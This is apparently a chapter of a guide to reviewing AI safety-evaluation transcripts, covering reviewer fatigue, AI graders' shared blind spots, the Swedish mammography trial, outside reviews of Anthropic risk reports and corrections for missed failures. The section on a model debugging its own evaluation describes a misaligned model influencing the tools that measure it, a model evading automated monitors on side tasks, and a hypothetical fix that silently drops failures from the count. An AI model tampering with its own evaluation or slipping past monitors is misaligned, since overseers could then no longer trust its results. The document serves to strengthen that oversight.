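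The evidence on double-checking medication is stronger against checks done as a formality than against independent ones. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30%, but only 11 of the double-checked prescriptions had an omission, so the reduction could be due to chance. The study also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking prevents more errors than single-checking. Most studies in that review hadn't established whether the checks were independent, so they can't show how well independent checks work.

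### Working less hard because someone else is checking

People may also put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to search images of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected, with marks on the defects it had found. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

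The share of defects missed roughly doubled, from 16% to 34%. Both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards and felt they were trying hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those who followed the robot paid less attention to what they looked at. If so, a team can't detect the problem from reading times or from a log of how far each reviewer scrolled. The human check was still useful, since it caught two-thirds of the defects the robot had missed.

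*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier experiments found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a poor partner. Loafing may therefore be most likely when the first reviewer has an excellent reputation, which is another reason to hide who read a transcript first.

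But even if the second reviewer can't see the first reviewer's answers, both know that someone else is checking the same work, so both may be less careful. If each then missed half of the failures, the pair would miss 25% even with unrelated errors, no better than one strained reviewer working alone. The team can detect this by comparing hit rates on seeded failures on days with and without a second reading. Telling reviewers that the second reading will reveal what they missed may also help, provided that they don't start flagging everything to protect themselves.

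### Re-checking only part of the material

Few teams can spare 200 hours to read every transcript twice. If they re-check only some, how they choose which ones determines which errors they can find.

Re-checking only flagged transcripts removes false alarms but can't recover misses. Many teams will be tempted to do it anyway, because flagged transcripts are few and look important. If a rested colleague with a 90% hit rate re-reads the strained reviewer's 542 flags, the colleague will wrongly dismiss four or five of the 45 real failures among them and find none of the 15 the reviewer missed, and both kinds of error always make the model look safer than it is.

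Re-reading the transcripts from tests for the most dangerous behavior is a better use of limited time. Suppose three of the 60 failures are of this kind, and those tests produced 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. A strained reviewer has a 58% chance of missing at least one of the three. A second reading of the 1,000 transcripts takes 20 hours and lowers that chance to 18% if the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, or to 40% if they correlate at 0.5.

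A random sample of the same size catches far fewer missed failures. It contains about six failures. The first reviewer has probably missed one or two of them, and the second reviewer will find about one of those. But a random sample also covers tests that nobody thought were dangerous, and reviewers can't predict which of their transcripts a colleague will read. A team could spend most of its re-checking hours on the dangerous tests and also re-check a small random sample of the rest.

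Labeling teams face a similar choice when several people label the same item, and they often take the majority's answer. If each labeler is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. But Liao and colleagues prove that extra votes help only if each labeler is more likely to be right than wrong. Ana and Ben each had a 35% chance of spotting a hard failure. A majority of three such people would catch only 28%, fewer than one person working alone. Flagging every item that at least one of them flagged would catch 73%.

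Liao and colleagues also developed a way to save money on repeated labels. Before a labeler starts an item, software predicts from the item, the labeler and how long they have been working whether they will disagree with the eventual majority. If the predicted risk is too high, it cancels the assignment. In simulations with recorded labels, this removed 35% of the repeats and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority's labels, as long as the team regularly recalibrated the predictions.

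That is a small loss for street pictures, but it could be serious when failures are rare. Changing 0.1% of the labels on 10,000 transcripts would affect ten of them, and in the worst case all ten could be among the 60 failures. The accuracy figure also measures agreement with the majority, so canceling the one labeler in five who caught a failure would count as correct. The method is better suited to routine labels than to the most dangerous categories.

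### Checking the report as well as the transcripts

Someone also has to check the report, because a second reading of the transcripts won't reveal a mistake in the argument built on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a check. Three teams tested the model for specific capabilities and summarized their findings in a report, which a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, then reviewed and critiqued. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive received both the report and the critique before making the final decision.

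The critics had many judgment calls to examine. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic was using to rule out a high level of ability in AI research, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

An internal team can discuss evidence that the company wouldn't publish and raise problems before the decision. But its members judge a report they have already read, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of the process whether they also check the transcripts. If they read only the report, they can find weak arguments in it but not failures that an evaluator missed.

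Outside reviewers have found mistakes in Anthropic's published reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report in May and found that it had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample and wording. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this and based its own conclusion partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Nothing suggests that fatigue caused the miscount, but a reader who hasn't spent weeks with the draft is more likely to notice such a mistake.

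The disagreement over the August 2026 risk report was more consequential. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling of the pace of progress is a threshold in the company's safety policy if AI is the plausible cause, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the project.

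According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

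METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) said the August report had understated the acceleration. METR found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

METR could reach this conclusion because it had unusually good access. Over 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, it received the private report, benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed staff. Many outside testers get only a few days. But METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Both organizations therefore relied on Anthropic's data, and an error in that data could have misled them both.

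METR's own estimate was also uncertain. Most of the team judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them. Outsiders can't easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can weigh METR's reputation and the remaining evidence, but they can't repeat its analysis.

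Reviews with the same name on them can rest on very different evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Such a review can test whether the report's conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but it can't easily reveal what the report left out. A published review should therefore list what the reviewers saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and who could change the text, as METR's reviews largely do.

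Outside and inside reviews can also influence each other. Anthropic gave METR drafts of its internal team's critique for both METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Reading an internal critique can direct outside reviewers to known weak points, but it can lead them to miss problems the insiders missed. For the second review, METR also saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can use this access and still form an independent view if they write down their main concerns before reading the internal critique.

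A review that comes late can change less. METR's correction appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it concerned. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't. An evaluation team that wants a re-check to affect its verdict has to reserve time before the sign-off, both for the re-check and for redoing work if the reviewer finds a problem.

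## Adding automated cross-checks

An AI grader can read all 10,000 transcripts from the earlier example overnight, so a team can get a second judgment even when it has no spare people. How many misses this prevents depends on how the team uses the grader's answers and whether the grader overlooks the same failures as the reviewers.

### Three ways to use a grader

Suppose the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, while the strained reviewer catches 75% of failures. The team could have both judge every transcript separately and flag any transcript that either of them flags. It could use the grader to sort the transcripts, so that the reviewer reads only the riskiest fifth. Or it could show the reviewer the grader's verdicts as advice. The table assumes that the grader's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's.

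| Arrangement | Hours of human reading | Failures missed (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strained reviewer alone | 200 | 15 |
| Grader judges everything separately | 200 | 3 |
| Grader sorts, reviewer reads the riskiest 2,000 | 40 | 17 |
| Grader advises the reviewer | 200 or fewer | 3 to 24 |

Separate judging saves no reading and adds about ten hours, because someone has to check the roughly 480 transcripts that only the grader flagged. If the evaluator's and the grader's errors correlate at 0.5, together they miss about 8 failures instead of 3.

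Sorting saves 160 hours. Under the signal detection model used earlier, a grader this good would put about 57 of the 60 failures in the riskiest 2,000 transcripts. The reviewer would miss 14 of those, and nobody would read the other three, so about 17 failures would go undetected. If the lighter load lets the reviewer rest and get back to a 90% hit rate, the total falls to about 9, fewer than the strained reviewer missed when reading everything.

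However, the unread pile is hard to check. If a colleague reads a random 1,000 of its 8,000 transcripts and finds no failures, the pile could still plausibly contain as many as 22.

When the grader's flags are advisory, the number of missed failures depends almost entirely on the reviewer. A reviewer who reads as carefully as before and accepts every correct flag misses only 3 failures. One who reads only the flagged items and overlooks a quarter of the failures among them misses 24.

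### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening offers the best test of sorting. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, AI software scored the images for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest. Cancer was about as common among these women as failures are in the transcript example.

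Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The 12% difference could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally common.

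Radiologists did this with far fewer readings when they used AI. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44.3%. The reduction for the whole trial was 44.2%. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work in the interim data, assuming 50 readings an hour.

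The rise in the hit rate probably overstates how many harmful misses the AI prevented. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and some might never have. An evaluation team has less reason to worry about this, because a real failure in a transcript matters regardless of when someone finds it.

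The sorting itself worked well. In the interim data, 7% of the women had the top score, and they had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 7 or less. Leaving those women's images unread would save another two-thirds of the readings, but these figures don't include the cancers that the radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 45% of interval cancers had the top score. Because a radiologist read every woman's images in the trial, the result supports dropping many second readings, but the trial didn't test the risk a team takes when it leaves 8,000 transcripts unread.

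The radiologists also knew each score before they decided. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence them, and expected fewer false alarms among low scores and fewer missed cancers among high ones. This design uses the prevalence effect, but in a safety evaluation built the same way, a failure that the software scored too low would get only one reading, from someone who expects to find nothing.

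The standard procedure was weaker than two independent readings, because the second radiologist could see the first one's decision. The trial therefore can't show whether AI sorting would match a blind second reading. It also involved 16 radiologists at a single reading center, most of them experienced. The software's makers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. Few safety teams have close to that many verified failures, and a new model may fail in ways that no earlier model did.

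Results from other countries are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in routine screening, where radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.7, with similar recall rates. There is also evidence for having AI and radiologists judge images separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers, with an interval from no change to a 9% rise. The trial also tested AI as a third reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, images above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this worked better than two radiologists alone.

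### Tireless, but wrong in the same places

A tired reviewer misses failures partly at random, so a second reading can catch many of them. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing each failure, independently on each reading, five readings would catch almost all of the 60 failures. An automated grader that misses 20% of them because it doesn't recognize deleted logs as a sign of trouble would miss the same 12 every time.

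Adding a different grader helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, they were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula that Hossain and colleagues use, *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ contain as much independent information as

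*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

unrelated judges. These three were worth about 1.4.

The three judges did much worse on safety. On 300 pairs from a dataset of safer and less safe replies, they averaged 71% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.60. Taking the majority's answer gave 68%, slightly below the average for a single judge. Two graders who each miss 20% of the 60 failures will both miss two or three of the same ones if their errors are unrelated, but about eight if their errors have a correlation of 0.60.

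Some of this correlation may come from errors in the labels. When a trusted label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If judges with unrelated errors were each wrong 4% of the time and 4% of the labels were also wrong, the judges' errors would seem to have a correlation of about 0.46. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the labels, the correlation barely changed, but they used ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumbered the bad labels. For judges that are right 92% of the time, bad labels could matter a lot.

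Other studies also find shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors, even when they had more time to reason. The study could not establish whether the cause was shared training, the wording of the rubric or disagreement among the human raters.

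Weaker models may be more useful as additional graders than their accuracy suggests. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general benchmark. On the safety pairs, combining six leading models with five small ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%, even though the small models were right only about 65% of the time.

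A team that uses several graders should also base its sample size on the number of transcripts rather than the number of votes. If ten graders each judge the same 100 transcripts, the sample size is 100, not 1,000, because verdicts on the same transcript are not independent. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating every vote as separate made a difference between two systems look statistically significant when an analysis by item did not.

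Graders can also agree more often without becoming more accurate. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations and compared its labels with GPT-5.4's on 10,000 of them. The two models agreed on 86% when they read the conversations, and on 94% when they read only a short summary of warning signs that AI models had already marked. Graders who work from the same summary all miss what it leaves out. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand to develop their categories, but they didn't compare the final labels with human ones. Their grader was also far more capable than the models whose conversations it labeled, an advantage that safety teams often lack.

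### Graders and their relatives

A grader may also score models like itself too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that nine judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, so excluding the judge's own answers isn't enough to remove this bias.

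Choosing a grader from another company may not be enough, because developers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favored models trained this way. The score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had written it, and 2.8% when a more distantly related model had. An outside team should therefore ask which models produced the training data before picking a grader.

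Most of these studies measured judgments of quality, not safety, and a judge might rate related models highly because their answers really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that researchers try to separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with verifiable answers. A safety team can do something similar by giving the grader seeded failures from several model families and comparing the share it catches from each.

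Differences in ability create another bias. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave less accurate models too much credit, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They gave more accurate models too little credit, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they couldn't answer correctly themselves. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a grader less accurate than the new model could therefore make that model look less dangerous than it is. Using the new model as its own grader maximizes the risk of favoritism. Where the questions allow it, the team can avoid choosing between these graders by using an answer key written by experts.

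### Calibrating a grader on rested people's labels

Calibration means comparing a grader's answers with answers the team trusts, then adjusting the grader or correcting its results. The trusted answers should come from people who are rested, as the red-team log defines it. If strained people provide them and miss a quarter of the failures, a grader that catches those failures will seem to raise false alarms, and the team may adjust it until it misses them too.

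A team can calibrate a grader in this order:

1. Before the model arrives, collect transcripts from earlier models, including known failures of every kind the evaluation is meant to detect.
2. Have two rested people label each one independently, and a third settle their disagreements.
3. Use half of the transcripts to adjust the grader's instructions and its threshold for flagging.
4. Measure its hit rate and false alarm rate on the other half, separately for each kind of failure.
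5. Fix the grader's version, instructions and threshold, and repeat step 4 if any of them changes.
6. When the new model arrives, have rested people label a sample of its transcripts to see whether the measured rates still hold.

The last step matters because a grader's errors depend on the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each grader separately for each model it grades.

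Calibrating the grader requires many failures. If it catches 80 of 100, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. At a prevalence of 0.6%, a random sample would need almost 17,000 transcripts to contain 100 failures, so most of the failures have to come from seeds or past evaluations. The team should report the grader's performance on each source separately, because seeds are often easier to catch than real failures.

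### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Even a biased grader can help to estimate how often a model fails. The grader labels every transcript, and people label a random sample of them. The team then calculates

failure rate = grader's rate on all transcripts + (people's rate − grader's rate on the sample).

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The part in brackets corrects the grader's average error. In the example, the grader flags 5.45% of the 10,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 1,000, it would flag about 54 or 55, while reviewers who made no mistakes would find about six real failures. The correction is therefore about −4.85 percentage points, which brings the estimate down to 0.6%, the true rate.

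This method is right on average, but it works poorly for such rare failures because the grader's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. With 1,000 human labels, the estimated number of failures in the full set would typically be off by about 66. If the team ignored the grader and multiplied the number of failures in the sample by ten, the estimate would typically be off by only 23.

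People can use the same 1,000 readings better by checking all 545 transcripts that the grader flagged and a random 455 of the others. The typical error then falls to about 15, which is still too large to tell 60 failures from the limit of 50. To reduce it to 5, people would have to read about 3,600 transcripts in total. That would take 72 hours at the usual pace, compared with 200 hours for reading everything.

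The formula works much better when failures are common, as they may be in a set of deliberately hostile prompts. Suppose 30% of 10,000 replies are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. An estimate of the failure rate from a thousand human labels alone would typically be off by 1.4 percentage points. Adding the grader's labels reduces the error to 0.8 points, about what 2,600 human labels would give.

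In both cases, the method corrects the grader's errors by treating people's answers as correct. If tired reviewers miss a quarter of the failures, the estimate in the transcript example will center on 45 instead of 60, however many labels the grader adds. So a few hundred labels from rested people may be more useful than thousands from an exhausted team.

### When people see the AI's answer

AI advice can change how people work, and the extra effort of disagreeing with it may matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The others also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

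People who had to supply the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the errors. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse, and slightly better in a simple comparison (68% against 66%). This trade-off would still be bad for a safety team, because missing a problem is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. The team can avoid it by letting reviewers flag a transcript with one key and having someone else write up the case later.

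A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did getting three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start. People with a more favorable view of AI accepted more errors. They may have differed in other ways too, so hiring skeptics wouldn't necessarily help. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the task's rules to spot. Reviewers of transcripts may similarly correct a grader's obvious slips but accept its misunderstandings of the rubric.

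*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested when to give such advice. Eight professionals looked for brief sleep disruptions in overnight recordings. In some sessions they saw the AI's suggestions from the start, and in others they first worked alone and then revised their answers with the AI's help.

In sessions where the professionals worked alone first, their hits rose from about 51 to 64 of 76 disruptions after they saw the AI's suggestions, and their false alarms rose from about 56 to 90. They readily added what the AI suggested but rarely withdrew anything. The AI alone had 73 hits and 137 false alarms. The reference answers came mostly from the same professionals' unaided work, so some of the new "false alarms" may have been real disruptions that most of them had overlooked.

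Their answers also moved closer to the hospital labels the researchers had used to train the AI. Their agreement with those labels rose from 0.42 to 0.56 on a combined measure of hits and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the experts' consensus stayed at 0.57. A grader calibrated on one team's labels could similarly pull other reviewers toward that team's habits, and the increased agreement would look like an improvement.

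Sessions were about half as long when people saw the AI's suggestions from the start, but people also undercounted the disruptions more, by about 24 percentage points on average, compared with the hospital's labels. One participant eventually looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished a session in five minutes. The study is weak evidence about when to show suggestions, because each arrangement used a different patient's recording, and some recordings may have been harder.

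The other evidence also favors having people make their own judgment before they see the automated result. Advance warnings didn't help people catch more weapons in the luggage experiment, and inspectors who checked circuit boards after a robot had done so missed more defects than those working alone. The Swedish radiologists did well despite seeing the risk scores beforehand, but no group in that trial read the images before seeing the scores, so we can't tell whether they would have done even better that way.

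Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they see the grader's. The software can then show them the transcripts that only the grader flagged, with the suspicious line marked. In the example, this second look adds ten hours to the original 200, a much smaller increase than in the sleep study. About 97% of these flags will be false alarms, so reviewers may be tempted to dismiss them all. A few seeded failures among them would show whether they do. Reviewers shouldn't withdraw their own flags because the grader disagrees. A third person should settle those cases.

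This order is probably even more important when reviewers are tired. A separate grader is especially useful to them because it is unlikely to miss the same things they do, but only if they don't let it decide for them. The sonar experiment can't establish whether the order matters more for tired people, because none of its participants worked tired without automated cues. If there isn't time to read every transcript, a team can let the grader choose which ones to review but hide its scores from the reviewers.

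### When a model debugs its own evaluation

A model can also affect its own result by changing the software that tests it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it. It also warned that teams with short timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

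Anthropic didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards, which it didn't specify.

Critics replied that Claude models did much of the evaluating, with little human supervision, and that a model good at deception would leave no evidence of it. The objection has some force, because Anthropic's second reason depends partly on the kind of testing the model had helped repair. The company also reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without triggering automated monitors. But some of the evidence didn't come from software the model could have changed. Outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model,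 and Anthropic's staff examined its internal workings. The disclosure is a reason to trust the in-house results somewhat less, but it isn't evidence that the model tampered with them.

A model could also distort its result unintentionally. Suppose a grading script keeps crashing on long transcripts, and the model fixes it by skipping the 1,000 longest. If those contain 15 of the 60 failures, even a perfect grader will count only 45, and the model will pass. A tired engineer might be relieved that the crashes have stopped and not check why.

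Using a different model for debugging removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a model from the same family may not be different enough. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on questions that contained misleading appeals to authority. Having a model from the same family check the answers raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 74%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of bias tested. A company that doesn't want to send an unreleased model's transcripts to a competitor could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

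A rested person should also read every change to code that selects transcripts, scores them or counts the results, no matter which model wrote it. This is easier if the team finishes that code before the final days and then accepts only urgent fixes. After each fix, the team can rerun the scoring on a few hundred transcripts for which it already knows the correct verdicts, including some very long ones, and investigate any verdict that changes. The model that writes the fixes shouldn't have access to this set. In the example, the check would reveal the skipped transcripts within minutes, even if the person who approved the fix was too tired to notice them.

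## Choosing a design and deciding when a verdict may be given

In the running example, the team's limit is 50 failures in 10,000 transcripts, and the model passes on the raw count because the strained reviewer finds 45. But if the same reviewer caught 30 of 40 seeded failures, they probably found only about 75% of the real ones. Dividing 45 by 0.75 gives an estimate of 60 failures, so the model fails because it is over the limit.

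### Correcting the count for misses

The division is a simple case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders, but the arithmetic is the same for people:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate).

The strained reviewer flags 5.42% of the transcripts, with a false alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 75%. The formula gives 0.42 / 70, or 0.6%, which matches the true count of 60 failures. But the estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate the team assumes. If the team believed it was 5.2%, the estimate would fall to 32 failures, and at 4.8% it would rise to 88. A team should therefore have a colleague confirm every flag before counting failures. The false alarm rate is then zero, and the team can divide the number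 of confirmed failures by the hit rate.

The hit rate is uncertain too. The reviewer caught 30 of 40 seeds, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%, which puts the estimate anywhere from 75 down to 52. The model fails across that range, and would pass only if the true hit rate were at least 90%.

Luck also affects how many failures a reviewer finds. If we allow for this and for the uncertain hit rate, the 10,000 transcripts contain roughly 47 to 75 failures. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend is wider, from 44 to 87, because it treats the transcripts as a sample of everything the model might do. The model could be just under the limit, but the team has no grounds for passing it.

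One workable rule is to pass a model only if the top of the interval is within the limit, fail it if the estimate is above the limit, and otherwise give no verdict until there is better evidence. A rested reviewer who caught 180 of 200 seeds could then pass a model with up to about 40 confirmed failures, while the strained reviewer could pass one with at most 29. If a model had 40 real failures, the rested reviewer would find about 36 and the model would pass. The strained reviewer would find about 30, so the model might get no verdict. Strain can therefore also keep a model that is within the limit from passing.

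*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction works badly when the hit rate is low. Suppose a reviewer catches only 12 of 40 seeds and finds 18 real failures. The estimate is again 60, but the plausible hit rates now give a range from 40 to 100.

The corrected count is also wrong if the seeds are unlike the real failures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) makes this point about errors that concentrate on harder items. If the reviewer catches 75% of the seeds but only 65% of the real failures, the corrected count is 60 when the true total is about 69. Since seeds tend to be too easy, a corrected count is more likely to be too low than too high.

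A count of zero can't be corrected, because zero divided by any hit rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but people then confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In an earlier analysis, the same check had caught two of nine recurring problems.

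The AI judge behind that check noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But the check that could block a release never used the judge's quality scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well AI graders spot problems, but a good reason to measure the hit rate at the end of the process. A seeded failure should count as caught only if it reaches the final tally.

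### Comparing whole designs

The table compares four ways to review the 10,000 transcripts. We assume that the AI grader catches 80% of failures when it judges separately. For the design in which it sorts transcripts, we also assume that 95% of failures are among the 2,000 it sends to a rested reviewer, who catches 90% of the failures they read. The correlated column uses a correlation of 0.5, and the read counts exclude the work of confirming flags.

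| Design | Human reads | Misses, unrelated errors | Misses, correlated errors | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One strained reviewer | 10,000 | 15 | 15 | Nobody checks what the reviewer passes |
| Two strained reviewers | 20,000 | 4 | 9 | Both may tire and skim in the same places |
| Strained reviewer and separate AI grader | 10,000 | 3 | 8 | Both may overlook an unfamiliar kind of failure |
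| AI sends 2,000 to a rested reviewer | 2,000 | 9 | 7 | Nobody reads the other 8,000 |

With unrelated errors, the strained reviewer with a separate grader misses the fewest failures, and sorting ranks third. With correlated errors, sorting misses the fewest. The two designs with separate judgments miss a failure only if both judges miss it, so they miss more when the judges share blind spots. Sorting misses a failure if either the AI or the reviewer misses it. If they struggle with the same failures, some of those the AI leaves out are ones the reviewer would have missed anyway.

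Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so the differences in the last column are too small to choose a design by. How badly each design can fail matters more. If a separate grader catches nothing, the team still has only the reviewer's 15 misses, but if a sorter sends only 60% of the failures to the rested reviewer, the team misses about 28. Sorting beats the strained reviewer alone only if the sorter sends on at least 83% of the failures. A sorter that picks out 95 of 100 known failures probably meets that threshold, provided the new model's failures resemble the known ones.

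A team with time for 200 hours of reading should usually add a separate grader before adding a second strained reviewer, since the grader does about as well with half the human reading. A second person is the better choice if the team has no measured hit rate for the grader, or if the likely failures are a kind that no earlier model showed. If the team has only 40 hours, sorting is the realistic option, with someone reading a random sample from the unread pile as a check.

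Rest improves the result in both columns. If a rested reviewer and the separate grader both read everything, they would miss one failure if their errors were unrelated and five if their errors were correlated. But reading everything would take the reviewer 200 hours, or about 44 person-days at the pace of the sample rota, compared with nine person-days for the 2,000 sorted transcripts.

All four designs also need the correction for misses. With sorting and unrelated errors, the reviewer finds 51 failures on average, so using the raw count would still wrongly pass the model more than a third of the time. The coordinator also has to plant the seeds among all 10,000 transcripts before sorting, which would give a measured hit rate of about 86% and the correct estimate of 60. Planting them only among the 2,000 selected transcripts would give a hit rate of 90% and an estimate of 57.

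### Rules to fix before testing starts

A team should decide what counts as good enough before it has any results, because a team that has found 48 failures and has a launch on Thursday can easily persuade itself that what its tired evaluators read on Tuesday was read well enough. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything. It does not cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results, so teams have to write their own rules for giving a verdict.

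These rules would suit the running example. The numbers are illustrative.

| Question | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| How low may the hit rate go? | At least 80% on 200 seeds, with false alarms on at most 8% of known harmless transcripts |
| How large may the backlog grow? | No more than the remaining reviewers can read at 225 transcripts a day each |
| Who may stop the clock? | Any evaluator. Only someone with no responsibility for the release date may restart it |
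| What happens to work below standard? | Its "harmless" judgments don't count until a rested person repeats them. Confirmed failures still count |
| Which outcomes are possible? | Pass, fail or not assessed |

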